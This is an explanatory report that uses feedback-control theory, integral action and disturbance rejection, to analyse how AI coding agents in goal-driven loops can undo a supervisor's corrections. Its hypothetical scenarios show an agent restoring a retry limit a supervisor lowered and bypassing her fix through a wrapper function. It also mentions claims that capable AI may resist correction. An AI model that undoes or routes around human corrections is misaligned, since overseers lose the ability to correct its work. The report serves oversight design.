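# Integral action and disturbance rejection as a model of how AI loops undo human corrections

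## What feedback, disturbances and integral action are

Feedback control is the engineering of devices that measure a result and use the measurement to choose their next action. Thermostats, cruise control and the float valve in a toilet tank all work this way. Engineers build such devices because conditions change. When the weather changes or a car reaches a hill, a machine that follows a fixed schedule drifts away from the result its owner wanted. *Disturbance rejection* means holding the result steady despite such changes. When a disturbance persists, the standard way to reject it completely is *integral action*, which adds up past error and acts on the total.

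Some AI systems now run in similar loops. In a *replanning loop*, an AI system plans, acts, checks the result against a goal and plans again if the check fails. People intervene in these loops to change a file, reverse an action or tighten a setting. Such a change may act on the loop as a disturbance, as cold air does on a thermostat, and a loop that handles disturbances well might then undo it. The control theory behind this worry is well established, but applying it to AI loops is largely inference.

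### A heater and an open window

Suppose a room has an electric heater, a thermometer, and a control unit set to 20°C. Most household thermostats only switch a furnace on and off, but this unit can set the heater to any power. Someone opens a window on a cold day and leaves it open.

The *plant* is what the loop acts on, here the room. (Textbooks usually include the heater in the plant too, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The *controller*, here the control unit, determines the next action based on the measured result. The *target* is the value the loop works to reach and keep, here 20°C. Control engineers call it the "setpoint" or "reference". The *error* is the target minus the measured result, so a reading of 18°C means an error of 2 degrees. A *disturbance* is an outside influence on the plant that does not come from the controller, such as the cold air from the window. *An Overview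 and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, lists the opening of doors and windows among the changes a room thermostat has to handle.

That definition applies regardless of who caused the disturbance or why. A gust may have blown the window open, or a person may have opened it because the room was stuffy. The thermometer reading falls by the same amount in both cases, and the controller receives only that reading.

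The error also depends on the *measured* result, which can differ from the real one. The same chapter retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap, which kept the reading within the limit while the batch was dangerously hot.

### A coding agent that reruns its tests

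A coding agent is an AI model that can read and edit a program's files and run commands on a computer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the company's coding agent as moving through three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Tests are short programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* advises engineers to give the agent a way to check its work, such as running tests, so that it keeps revising until the check passes.

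The terms of control theory apply fairly well to a coding agent trying to make tests pass. The plant is the set of files, the target is for every test to pass, and the error is whatever tests still fail. A disturbance is any change to the files that the agent did not make, such as a library update that breaks a function, a colleague's change to shared code, or an edit by the person supervising the job.

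A *harness* is the ordinary software that runs a model's commands and returns the results to it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that agent execution is a closed-loop process in which the harness acts as the controller, while the language model alone is "open-loop", meaning that it can correct itself only through the results the harness returns. For judging a particular loop, it is simpler to count the model and the harness together as the controller, because both are needed to turn a failed test into the next edit.

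Suppose a payment function retries a failed charge five times. A supervisor finds that the retries sometimes bill customers twice, and changes the limit to one retry while a coding agent is working on the same program. An older test still expects five retries, so the next test run fails. The agent traces the failure to the changed line and restores the old limit, which undoes the supervisor's correction. We would want the agent to take the same steps if a faulty library update had caused the failure.

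The comparison with the heater has limits. An error of 2 degrees has a size and a direction, but a list of failed tests has no obvious equivalent of either. The heater's controller also never finishes, while a coding loop usually does. In the setup Anthropic documents for long jobs, a model checks a stated condition after each turn, and the loop ends once the condition holds. If a person makes an edit after that, no controller responds to it until somebody restarts the loop.

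### Acting on present error and on past error

*Proportional action* responds to the present error, and doubling the error doubles the response. Suppose that 1,000 watts hold the closed room at exactly 20°C, and that the controller adds 300 watts for every degree below that. The open window drains a steady 600 watts, if we ignore the fact that a cooler room loses less heat. As the room cools, the heater's output rises until the temperature settles at 18°C, where the 2-degree error produces the extra 600 watts needed. The room cannot return to 20°C because the error there would be zero, so the controller would add no extra heat and the room would start to cool again.

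Engineers call the remaining 2 degrees the *offset*. A stronger response shrinks it. At 600 watts per degree, the room would settle at 19°C. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* works through the same effect for a cruise control. With a fixed throttle, a 1 percent slope slows a car travelling at 65 mph by 5 mph. With strong proportional feedback, the same slope slows it by only about 0.05 mph. Designers can strengthen the response only so far, because real systems react with a delay, and a controller that responds too strongly to a late reading overshoots, then overshoots the other way. The same fault makes a public-address system squeal when its microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeakers.

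*Integral action* responds to the sum of past error. With integral action, the heater's controller adds the current error, in degrees, to a running total every minute and supplies an extra 10 watts for each unit of the total. While the room is below 20°C, the total and the heating keep growing, even if the error is only a tenth of a degree. When the room is too warm, the error is negative and the total shrinks. The loop can settle only when the error is zero. The total is then 60, which adds 600 watts and holds the room at 20°C with the window still wide open.

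The present error now contributes nothing to the heating. The stored total supplies all the extra heat and matches the disturbance exactly, although the controller contains no description of a window. Åström and Murray (2020) state more generally in *Feedback Systems* that after a constant disturbance at the plant's input, the result returns to its target and the controller's output settles at whatever value compensates. A short proof shows that if the loop settles, the error must be zero, even when the plant is not linear. If someone then shuts the window, the stored total is still 60, so the room runs too warm until negative errors bring the total down.

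Controllers normally include integral action. Åström and Murray cite a survey of controllers on more than 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4 percent used only proportional and integral action. Another 3.7 percent added a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing and matters little for constant disturbances.

### How automatic reset replaced a hand adjustment

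Offset troubled engineers long before they had a theory of it. James Watt's fly-ball governor, which he adapted to the steam engine around 1788, used two weighted balls that spun with the engine. When a new load slowed the engine, the balls dropped and their levers opened the steam valve, which restored most of the lost speed. The governor could not restore all of it, because the balls had to stay lower to hold the valve further open, and they stayed lower only if the engine ran slower. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* explains that to recover the exact speed, somebody had to change the length of the rod between the lever and the valve.

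Factory controllers of the 1920s, which moved valves by air pressure, had the same weakness once they used proportional action. Control Global's *The power of external-reset feedback* (2006), by the process control consultant F. Greg Shinskey, describes how a screw and spring set the *bias*, the output the controller gives when the error is zero. If a controller fills a tank with its bias at half-open, the level settles on target only when the outflow matches the flow through a half-open valve. Operators could correct the level by shifting the setpoint or by turning the bias screw, a job that became known as "manual reset". Either fix worked only until the outflow changed again. In the heated room, manual reset means raising the bias from 1,000 to 1,600 watts while the window is open. After someone shuts the window, the room ends up 2 degrees too warm.

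Shinskey credits the automatic version to Clesson Mason of the Foxboro Company, in 1929. Mason replaced the bias spring with a bellows that took its air from the controller's output, so the current output gradually became the new bias. A narrow restriction in the air line slowed this change, because a direct connection would have made the valve slam between open and shut. Once the bias equals the output, no offset can remain. *Development of the PID Controller* (Bennett, 1993) dates Mason's patent application to September 1930 and the product, the Stabilog, to September 1931. The Stabilog sold poorly at first because customers did not understand it, and Foxboro relaunched it in 1934 with an explanatory brochure.

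People called the new feature "automatic reset" because it replaced resetting by hand. According to Shinskey, "integral" did not become the common term until 1970, although Nicolas Minorsky had set out the mathematics in 1922. This may be because Minorsky's work was on how a good helmsman steers a ship. Bennett points out that engineers in different fields had no common language for control at the time.

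*Optimum Settings for Automatic Controllers* (Ziegler and Nichols, 1942) gives the clearest early measurements of the effect of integral action, then called automatic reset. Ziegler and Nichols applied a sustained disturbance that required a 2.8 psi change in the controller's output air pressure. With proportional action at 5 psi per inch of movement of the recording pen, the pen settled 0.56 inches from the setpoint, an offset equal to 2.8 divided by 5. With automatic reset switched on, the pen returned to the setpoint. Faster reset returned it sooner but caused more and longer oscillation. They wrote that automatic reset's "only purpose is to eliminate offset", and they counted its tendency to destabilise the loop among its bad features.

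Bennett's history describes a controller that the Leeds & Northrup Company sold as a "proportional step" controller. About once a minute, the mechanism measured the deviation and ran a motor for a time proportional to it. The motor moved a valve, which then stayed where the motor had left it. The valve's position was therefore the sum of all the earlier corrections, so the device had integral action even though it was sold as proportional. A loop can thus have integral action without an explicit running total, as long as each correction adds to the ones before. A coding agent's edits also stay in the file, but whether they add up in this way has to be checked for each loop.

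### When the correction is the disturbance

In Bennett's account, the inventors watched human operators, noticed that a good operator makes up for persistent error, and built machines that did the same. The operator in that story helps to hold the target, but a person can also work against it. Suppose she opened the window because 20°C is too warm and she would like 17°C. A heater on a plain timer, which takes no measurements, leaves her all the cooling from the window. Proportional action leaves her 2 degrees of it. Integral action leaves her none once the loop has settled, so she sits in a draught at 20°C. If she had turned the dial down to 17°C instead, the same controller would have worked to give her the temperature she wanted.

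This report examines the claim that if a human correction reaches a loop as a disturbance, the features that make the loop reliable also remove the correction, even though the loop has no motive to resist. In the payment example, the supervisor's edit was a disturbance, because the old test still expected five retries and set the loop's target.

People often make a different claim about AI, that a sufficiently capable system will want to avoid correction because correction could stop it from achieving its goals. Unlike the disturbance claim, which also applies to a heater, this one requires the system to have motives and foresight. Both claims could be true of the same system, and an observer who sees a single edit disappear cannot tell which one explains it. If disturbance rejection is the only cause, an accidental change with the same effect on the tests should vanish as fast as the supervisor's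 deliberate one. A system that undid deliberate corrections more readily than accidental changes, or concealed that it had done so, would need some further explanation.

The question has become more pressing because OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported in July that a model built for very long tasks often kept trying when it met restrictions where earlier models had stopped. This persistence is not evidence of integral action, because a system can keep making fresh attempts without accumulating anything from one to the next.

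Researchers have only begun to apply control theory to AI agents of this kind. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a survey and proposal on governing companies' AI agents, calls the transfer "recent and accelerating". Its examples include industrial agents that each receive an explicit controlled variable and setpoint, and safety filters whose verdicts go back into the agent's planning instead of merely blocking an action. *RAudit* (2026) uses proportional, integral and derivative terms to audit a language model's reasoning, but describes the control framework as an approximation, because language-model agents are not linear systems with fixed properties and behave partly at random. A coding agent has no ready counterpart to the heater's 300 watts per degree, since it may respond to the same failed test with a one-line fix one day and a rewrite the next.

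## Find what the loop holds constant and where a human edit enters

To predict which way a loop will push against an edit, a person needs a drawing of the loop that shows its target, measurement, controller, action and plant, and marks where the edit enters. She doesn't need figures such as watts per degree. In the heated room, turning down the dial worked but opening the window did not, because only the dial changed the target.

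Two current coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each have a mode for working toward a stated goal without a prompt for every step. Most of the loop diagram can be drawn from the companies' documentation. The predictions below about human edits are inferences from that documentation, and neither company has reported them as results.

### Drawing the loop for two coding agents

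In Claude Code, a user types `/goal` followed by a condition, such as every test in a certain folder passing. The agent then works in *turns*, each of which may include many edits and commands. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, a smaller model receives the condition and the conversation so far and returns one of three verdicts. "Met" and "impossible" both end the goal, while "not yet met" starts another turn, with the smaller model's reason as guidance.

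The smaller model runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what already appears in the conversation. The timing of a human edit therefore matters. Suppose the supervisor from the payment example changes the retry limit from five to one just after the agent's last test run. The conversation still shows every test passing, so the smaller model may return "met", and the goal ends with her change in place and a test that would now fail. If she had made the change before that run, the test would have failed and the agent would have had a failure to repair.

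Codex has a similar feature called Goal mode. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criterion. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* requires the agent to compare the goal with concrete evidence, such as test results or changed files, before marking it complete. The working agent makes this judgment itself, whereas Anthropic gives it to a fresh model. The Codex agent can also rerun the tests during this check, so it may catch a late edit.

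| Part of the loop | Heated room | Claude Code `/goal` | Codex Goal mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20°C | The condition the user typed | The goal text |
| Measurement | Thermometer reading | Test output in the conversation, as a smaller model judges it | Test output and other evidence, as the working agent judges it |
| Controller | Control unit | Working agent, smaller model and surrounding software | Working agent and surrounding software |
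| Action | Heater power | Edits and commands | Edits and commands |
| Plant | The room | The project's files | The project's files, or a copy of them in the cloud |

The effective target for the retry limit can be hard to find because the condition that all tests must pass doesn't specify it. The target is the number five in a test file, which sits among the same files as the plant, where the agent can change it. Anthropic recommends that users list what must stay unchanged during the work, and gives the example "no other test file is modified". This is a sensible guard against an agent that passes tests by rewriting them. But it also rules out the easiest way for the agent to accommodate the supervisor, which is to update the old test, so it probably makes the agent more likely to undo her edit.

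A person may also be wrong about where the plant is. Codex can work on a user's machine or in the cloud, where it makes a separate copy of the project. If a supervisor edits the copy on her laptop during a cloud run, she hasn't changed the plant, and her edits stay separate from the agent's until somebody merges the two copies. OpenAI also warns users against letting two Codex conversations modify the same files. If they did, each agent's edits would be disturbances to the other, with no human involved.

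### How much of the controller is the model

The table counts the harness, the software surrounding the model, as part of the controller, but researchers draw this boundary in different places. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat the language model's way of choosing actions as the controller, which they call the regulator, and tool results as the feedback. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* treats the harness as the controller.

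At each step, the harness selects part of the record of the job and assembles it into the text the model reads. It then carries out the model's reply, filters the result, and decides whether to retry or stop. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the harness includes in that text.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports a trial of three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The simplest harness had no retries or verification. The fullest one checked the model's work at every step, watched for repeated actions, and could return to any of the last ten saved states. Going from the simplest to the fullest raised the success rate by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, while swapping models within a single harness changed it by 2.5 to 5 points.

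Some of that gap arose because the experimenters picked models with similar scores and very different harnesses. The trial also measured solved tasks, not what happens to human edits. But it does show that the same model can behave quite differently in different software, so we can learn little about one product by testing another that uses the same model.

Some harness features could remove a human edit without any decision by the model. For example, if restoring a saved state reset the project's files as well as the agent's memory, it would erase any changes a person had made since the save.

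A supervisor may need to know which part of a deployed agent undid her edit, since changing the model's instructions won't fix a fault in the rollback software. That is a reason to distinguish the model from its harness even though people deploy them together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* defends this division only for comparing models, and accepts that it is artificial for deployed agents.

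### What a message or an interruption does

In Claude Code, the command `/goal clear` removes a goal, and a new `/goal` replaces it. If the goal is running as an unattended process, Ctrl+C stops it. Anthropic does not specify what happens to the goal when a user interrupts a turn in an ordinary session. Closing the session only pauses an unfinished goal, because Claude Code restores it when the user comes back.

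An ordinary message seems to leave the stored condition unchanged, since the documented way to change it is to set a new one. But the message joins the conversation, which both the working agent and the smaller model read. If the supervisor types that the rule is now one retry, she may influence what the agent does next and how the smaller model judges the result, but the condition is still that all tests pass.

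Codex makes these distinctions more explicitly. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a technical reference for programs that connect to Codex, lists separate commands for adding a user's input to a turn in progress, cancelling the turn, and setting the goal. An interruption pauses the goal. A follow-up message steers the work without pausing the goal, and Codex will not start a new turn by itself while a message is waiting. Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)* traces this last rule through the source code and describes it as letting the user win. The user's message takes priority for the next turn, but once that turn ends, Codex can go back to working toward the old goal text if the goal is still active.

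In May, the developer account ammar-agent (2026), in *fix*, changed another coding tool so that any message a person types pauses the goal by default. Suppose the supervisor types "I've set the limit to one" and goes to lunch. In Codex, her message steers the current work but the goal keeps running. The other tool stops the loop, which she may not have intended, and her edit is safe until somebody presses resume.

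The model may also lose a message sooner than a goal. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once, Codex may summarise it and discard details that seem less relevant. Codex sends the goal text to the model again separately. Willison (2026) noted in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that Codex appears to run the goal feature mainly through prompts it inserts automatically at the end of a turn. 60ke's source code analysis, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, reports that one of these prompts repeats the objective whenever a turn ends with the goal still active.

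On a long job, the supervisor's remark could be lost in a summary while the old goal is repeated in full. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* advises users whose progress reports become vague to tighten the goal instead of adding one-off instructions. The same advice suits corrections, and the Codex app has a button for editing the goal text during a run.

### Loops that end and loops that come back

A loop that has ended cannot undo a later edit, and Claude Code does not restore a finished goal even when someone resumes the session. If the supervisor changes the retry limit an hour after a payment goal succeeds, her edit stays, and the old test will fail the next time someone runs it.

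That may be a machine. Anthropic documents a `/loop` command that repeats a prompt at a fixed interval until somebody stops it or Claude decides the work is done, and mentions nightly tests as a typical scheduled job. If the team has a scheduled agent that runs the tests each night and repairs whatever fails, it will find the failure overnight and may well put the limit back to five, after the supervisor has seen her edit hold all afternoon.

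A *Stop hook*, a check that runs each time the agent finishes a turn and can send it back to work, is easier to overlook. The hook is stored in a settings file and applies to every session within its scope, so it outlasts the job it was written for. If it requires all tests to pass, a colleague who opens a session a week later to correct a spelling mistake could trigger it again, and the agent might set the retry count back to five before it finishes.

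A goal may still be active when the screen is idle. If the agent in Claude Code goes several turns without using a tool, the software stops the loop but keeps the goal, and the checks resume after the user's next prompt. A supervisor who makes an edit during this pause and then asks an unrelated question may therefore restart the loop. According to Anthropic, a usage limit also pauses a goal without clearing it. Codex stops substantive work when a goal reaches its budget, which OpenAI says is different from completing the goal. Checking the goal's status is safer than relying on an idle screen, and it takes one command in either product.

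### Five places where an edit can enter

The table below applies the payment example to a loop that is still running. The goal is for all payment tests to pass. One old test expects five retries, but the supervisor wants only one retry and doesn't explain why.

| Where the edit enters | What the supervisor does | Likely response | What becomes of the one-retry limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant, once | Changes the limit to one | The test fails and the agent traces the failure to her change | It goes back to five |
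| Plant, on every cycle | Installs a script that resets the limit to one before each test run | The agent repairs it repeatedly, finds another route or gives up | The line stays at one during tests, but its effect may not last |
| Measurement | Tells the test software to skip the old test | No failure appears | It stays, and so would any other limit |
| Target | Changes the old test to expect one retry | The function now fails the test, so the agent changes the limit to one | It stays, and the loop restores it if something else changes it |
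| Connection to the controller | Pauses the goal, then changes the limit | None while the goal is paused | It stays until someone resumes the goal, then goes back to five |

**A one-off change to the plant** is what most people would try first. The agent's next write replaces her edit, though the edit may feel permanent because a file keeps whatever somebody last wrote in it. Undoing such a change does not require integral action. A heater with only proportional action also recovers after somebody opens a door for a minute and then shuts it. The prediction in this row is likely only if the agent treats the old test as fixed. If the agent decides that the test is out of date and updates it, her limit survives.

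**A sustained push on the plant** corresponds to the open window. The agent can respond in many ways, unlike the heater, which has only one. If a script keeps resetting the limit to one, the agent might write a second function that calls the payment function five times and point the test at that. The supervisor's line is untouched, but customers pay twice again. Judging whether an edit survived therefore means checking the behaviour she cared about as well as the line she changed. In Claude Code the smaller model might instead return "impossible", which ends the goal and leaves her limit in place. In general, how much of a sustained edit lasts depends on how strong the response is and on what accumulates. The next section has the calculation for simple loops.

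**A change to the measurement** works like the thermometer under the cold tap. Skipping the test protects the retry limit of one only because the loop no longer measures retries. If the agent later set the limit to fifty while working on something else, no test would fail.

**A change to the target** is equivalent to turning the dial. The supervisor doesn't need to edit the payment function, but she does have to find every place where the target is written down. Suppose she changes the goal text to require one retry but leaves the old test in place, and the goal still requires all tests to pass. No version of the function can meet both requirements, so the agent may choose between them or the run may fail.

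**Disconnecting the controller** protects an edit for as long as the controller stays disconnected. It can also apply to a single action. In its Manual mode, Claude Code asks before running any command or making any edit that the user's settings don't already allow, so a supervisor who is watching can refuse the change that would restore five retries. The goal stays active, so the agent may propose the change again.

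The same edit can belong in different rows for different loops. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems such as power grids and robots, and describes a common arrangement in which a language model acts as a slow supervisor. The model chooses targets and limits for a fast conventional controller, which keeps the latest values until the model sends new ones. Suppose such a model supervises the heated room's thermostat. A person who turns the dial to 17°C changes the target of the heater's controller, and the room cools. But for the model, the dial is part of the plant. When the model next checks the room, it may find the temperature below its own target and turn the dial back to 20°C. To make a target change last, a person has to make it in the outermost loop that can still write to that target.

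An edit can also vanish for a reason that none of the five rows covers. Wang and colleagues describe "feedback blindness", in which a language model repeats its earlier plan without taking in the latest tool results. An agent with this fault could rewrite the payment function from memory of the old version and bring back five retries even though every test had passed. Updating the test beforehand would not have prevented this, because no error caused the reversal. At most, the updated test might have failed afterwards and let the agent notice its mistake.

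### Treating human input as a separate signal

Engineers can also write the drawing as equations. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, do this for AI agents that help to control physical systems, and they give human input a variable of its own. With the delays left out, the core of their framework is:

- *dx/dt = f(x, u, w)*: the plant's state *x* changes according to the controller's action *u* and outside disturbances *w*.
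- *y = h(x, w)*: the agent observes *y*, which depends on the state and the disturbances.
- *I = {y, m, z, r}*: the agent's information consists of that observation, its memory *m*, the output of its tools *z*, and input from humans or other agents *r*.
- *ζ = Γ(I)*: a rule Γ turns that information into the goal descriptor *ζ*.
- *u = π(I; θ, ζ)*: the agent's policy π chooses an action from its information, its adjustable parameters *θ* and the goal.

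The supervisor can express the same wish in three ways, and each enters the loop at a different point. If she edits the payment function, her edit is part of *w*, and the agent learns of it only through *y*. If she sends the agent a message, the message is *r*. If she gives it a new goal, she changes *ζ*.

Eslami and Yu define an agent's level of agency by which parts of its own control system it may alter while running. At the lowest of their five levels everything is fixed, including the goal, and at the highest the agent can revise the goal. If the goal *ζ* is fixed, a correction sent as a message can affect the agent's next action without changing the goal. Codex is close to this arrangement during a run. The model may start a goal or mark it complete, but only the user or the surrounding software can pause, resume or clear it. This helps prevent the agent from switching to an easier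 goal. A supervisor who wants a lasting change should therefore edit the goal herself rather than count on the agent to do it after reading her message.

Giving human input its own variable assumes that something separates it from other inputs before the agent acts. A deployed coding agent may have nothing that does this. The version history may show who changed a line, if the person committed the change and the agent checks. Otherwise the correction stays in *w*, even though the equations have a place for it in *r*.

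The framework also assumes the human's message is clear. Eslami and Yu represent human input as the intended meaning plus a term for ambiguity, then set the ambiguity to zero and leave it for later work. A supervisor might write "keep retries low for now". The agent would have to decide whether two counts as low, and whether "for now" lasts beyond the current turn.

A third assumption, that the signals stay separate once they reach the model, can fail in Codex. Codex has distinct commands for messages and goals, but the model receives both as text. 60ke found that Codex inserts its reminder of the goal as a hidden user message, with a marker around it. The old goal and the supervisor's correction can therefore both reach the model labelled as coming from the user, and the model has to tell them apart by reading them.

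The theorems in Eslami and Yu give conditions under which a system settles while its agent adapts, switches strategies and waits for tools. The plant equations in those theorems omit *w*, so the results don't cover how much of an outside edit remains. The framework is still useful for checking which variable in a loop each possible human action would reach.

### When one edit enters at two points

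People often explain their corrections. Suppose the supervisor changes the retry limit from five to one and tells the agent that five retries bill some customers twice. Her edit enters at the plant and makes the old test fail, which gives the agent a reason to restore the limit of five. But her message, which enters through the conversation, is a reason to keep the limit at one, and it may change what the agent treats as the target.

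Telling the agent only that an edit was made might make matters worse. Control engineers often give a controller advance notice of a disturbance, which they call *feedforward*, so that it can start to cancel the disturbance before any error appears. Telling the agent only "I changed the retry limit in the payment function" could work the same way, because the agent then knows where to look when the test fails. To protect the edit, the human has to tell the agent that the limit should stay at one, or give a reason from which the agent can work that out.

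Where she records the reason affects how long it lasts. If she puts it in a comment beside the changed line, the agent sees it when it reads the file but may delete it when it rewrites the line. If she gives the reason in a conversation, a summary may drop it. If she records it only in the version history, the agent may never read it. If she puts it in the goal text, it comes back on every turn while the goal is active.

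The drawing cannot show what will happen when the two entries conflict, because that depends on how the model weighs the user's message against a failed test. An agent might follow the message and update the test, or it might follow the goal literally and restore the limit of five, particularly if the user has forbidden changes to test files.

A third possibility is that the agent could restore five retries and give each payment a unique reference number, so that the bank ignores repeat charges. The old test would pass and no customer would pay twice, but the supervisor's edit would be gone. That would be fine if double billing was her only concern, but if she also wanted fewer requests to go to the bank, the loop would have undone that part of her correction, which the agent could not have known about from the reason she gave.

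## Calculate how much of an edit survives

How much of an edit survives is easier to measure in a document with a target length, because a person can remove some of its lines and count how many come back. The payment example doesn't allow this, since the agent either restores the retry limit or leaves it alone.

Suppose an agent produces a status report every morning, with a target of 100 lines. A supervisor finds the reports too long and installs a rule that removes the last 20 lines of every draft. The agent counts the remaining lines and uses the difference from 100 to decide how many lines to request from a language model the next day. For now, assume the model writes exactly as many lines as the agent requests. The rule is a sustained edit to the plant, and the question is how many of those 20 lines stay gone once the loop settles. This example is invented, so its figures are calculated,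 not measured from a real agent.

### A request that depends only on the last error

An agent that requests 100 lines every day and ignores the count leaves the whole edit in place. The report is always 80 lines long, and the error is always 20 lines.

Now suppose the agent requests 100 lines plus half the last error. The first report has 80 lines, so the agent requests 110 the next day and gets 90. The error has dropped to 10, so the next request is 105 and the report shrinks to 85 lines. The errors run 20, 10, 15, 12.5, 13.75 and settle at 13.3, so about two-thirds of the edit survives.

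We can find that figure without following the loop day by day. Once the loop has settled, the error *e* is the same every day. The request is 100 + *e*/2 and the rule removes 20, which leaves a report of 80 + *e*/2 lines. The error is 100 minus that length, so *e* = 20 − *e*/2, and *e* = 20/1.5 = 13.3. For an edit of size *d* and an agent that requests *K* extra lines for each line of error:

*residual = d / (1 + K)*

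Åström and Hägglund derive a more general version in the textbook chapter *PID Control*, where *K* is multiplied by the plant's gain, which here is the number of lines the model writes for each line requested. A person could estimate *K* for a real loop by checking its log for how much more the agent requested after a shortfall of known size.

A stronger response leaves less of the edit, but only while *K* is below 1. With *K* at 0.9, 10.5 lines survive. With *K* at 1, the errors alternate between 20 and 0 forever, and above 1 they grow. This kind of agent therefore can't settle with less than half of the edit in place. The limit is this strict because the agent learns the result of each request a full day late. Plants that respond continuously often stay stable at higher gains. In an example from Åström and Murray, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50, 33 and 17 percent after a change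 of target, and the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

### A request that builds on the last request

Suppose we change one detail, so that the agent adds half the error to its previous request instead of to 100.

| Day | Request: 100 plus half the last error | Error | Request: previous request plus half the last error | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
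| 3 | 105 | 15 | 115 | 5 |
| 4 | 107.5 | 12.5 | 117.5 | 2.5 |
| Settled | 106.7 | 13.3 | 120 | 0 |

The two agents behave identically for two days. After that, the error in the second loop keeps halving, and the request climbs to 120 lines. The supervisor's rule still removes 20 lines every morning, but the finished report has 100 lines again.

The agent's request now includes 20 extra lines, which exactly offset the edit, although the agent has neither discovered the rule nor tampered with it. Like the Leeds & Northrup valve, the agent has integral action without a separate running total, because its latest request always equals 100 plus half the sum of all past errors. The errors add up to 40, and half of that is the 20 extra lines.

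The edit has some effect before the loop settles. Åström and Murray show that the total error after a constant disturbance is inversely proportional to the strength of the integral action. Here the reports fall short by a total of 40 lines. If the agent added only a tenth of the error each day, the total shortfall would be 200 lines, and the error would take about a week to halve. A supervisor who checked the report after two days would find about 84 lines and might conclude that her rule was working.

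The calculation covers only the report's length and, as with the retry limit, the supervisor may care about something else. If the last 20 lines held private customer details, a longer draft might move those details into the body, and her correction would fail. A rule that removed the details wherever they appeared would still work even if the agent restored the length with other material.

An edit can also survive because none of the agent's actions can counteract it. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) proves a similar result for a controller that adjusts a language model's internal activity while the model runs. The integral term exactly cancels the part of a disturbance that the controller's adjustments can counteract, and the rest remains.

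### Why the error must end at zero

Åström and Hägglund prove by contradiction that integral action leaves no steady error. They suppose that the loop has settled, so the controller's output and the error are both constant, but that the error is not zero. The integral term would then keep adding this error to its total, which would keep changing the controller's output. This contradicts the assumption that the output is constant, so the error must be zero.

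In symbols, a controller with proportional and integral action would have the settled output

*u₀ = K(e₀ + e₀t/Tᵢ)*

where *e₀* is the settled error, *t* is time and *Tᵢ* is a constant that determines how fast the integral term acts. The right-hand side stays constant as time passes only if *e₀* is zero. For the status report, the proof takes one line. The request changes by half the error every day, so if the request has stopped changing, half the error is zero.

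The argument holds for an edit of any size and for a nonlinear plant. Åström and Murray point out that it also holds if the plant's behavior changes over time. Suppose the model writes only 90 lines for every 100 requested. The agent that adds half the error to 100 now settles 20.7 lines short. The agent that builds on its last request ends up requesting 133.3 lines and gets a report of 100 lines. It compensates for both the model's shortfall and the supervisor's rule without distinguishing between them. Designers value integral action for this reason, since they rarely know the plant's gain precisely.

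The proof does assume that the loop settles. If the agent added 2.5 times the error to its request, the errors would run 20, −30, 45 and keep growing. A loop can also fail to settle because of the edit itself, so the wording of the supervisor's rule makes a difference:

| Rule | Where the request goes | Final length |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the last 20 lines | Settles at 120 | 100 |
| Remove a fifth of the lines | Settles at 125 | 100 |
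| Keep only the first 80 lines | Rises by 10 every day | 80 |

The cap holds because no request, however large, can push the count above 80. The request never settles, so the proof doesn't apply to the error, which stays at 20. A supervisor who wants a shorter report should therefore specify the length she wants rather than the amount to remove, as long as the agent can't change the rule or publish the report by another route.

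The other condition is that the controller's action is not at its limit. If the agent may request at most 110 lines, the report stays at 90 and 10 lines of the edit survive. The request has stopped changing only because it can't go any higher. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines such as robots, notes that integral action has its own failure mode in this situation, called windup, in which the stored total keeps growing although the action can't.

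Real loops can also depart from exact integral action. If the stored total gradually fades, part of the edit survives, as *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) proves for a method of steering language models. Part of the edit also survives if the check is tolerant. For example, if any report within 5 lines of the target passes, and the agent makes no further change after a pass, the request stops at 115 and 5 lines of the edit survive. Tolerant checks may be common in AI loops, where a check often returns only a pass or a fail.

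### A file that keeps its changes

So far, the model has written each report from scratch, but a coding agent's edits stay in the file. Suppose the report is now a single file of 100 lines that persists from day to day. Each day the agent counts the lines and adds half of the missing ones. It keeps no record of earlier days, so it is *memoryless*.

If the supervisor deletes 20 lines once, the gap shrinks from 20 to 10, 5, 2.5 and so on toward zero. These are the same errors as in the loop with the growing request, but this agent keeps no running total. The additions accumulate in the file because each day's new lines stay there.

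Engineers call a plant like this an integrator. Boyd's lecture slides, *Integral action*, give the example of a force acting on a mass. The mass's position depends on every push it has received, not only the present one. Boyd writes that control systems for such plants "automatically have integral action", because his definition counts an integrator anywhere in the loop. But to predict what happens to a sustained edit, we need to know whether the controller has its own integrator.

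Suppose the supervisor deletes 20 lines every day, just before the agent counts. The gap now runs 20, 30, 35, 37.5 and settles at 40. At that point the agent adds 20 lines a day and the supervisor deletes 20 lines a day, so the file swings between 60 and 80 lines. For an agent that closes a fraction *c* of the gap each cycle, the two changes balance when *c* times the gap equals the daily deletion *d*:

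*residual = d / c*

Here that is 20/0.5 = 40 lines, more than the supervisor removes in a day. An agent that closed the whole gap each time would still find the file 20 lines short at every count, but would then restore it to 100 lines until the next deletion.

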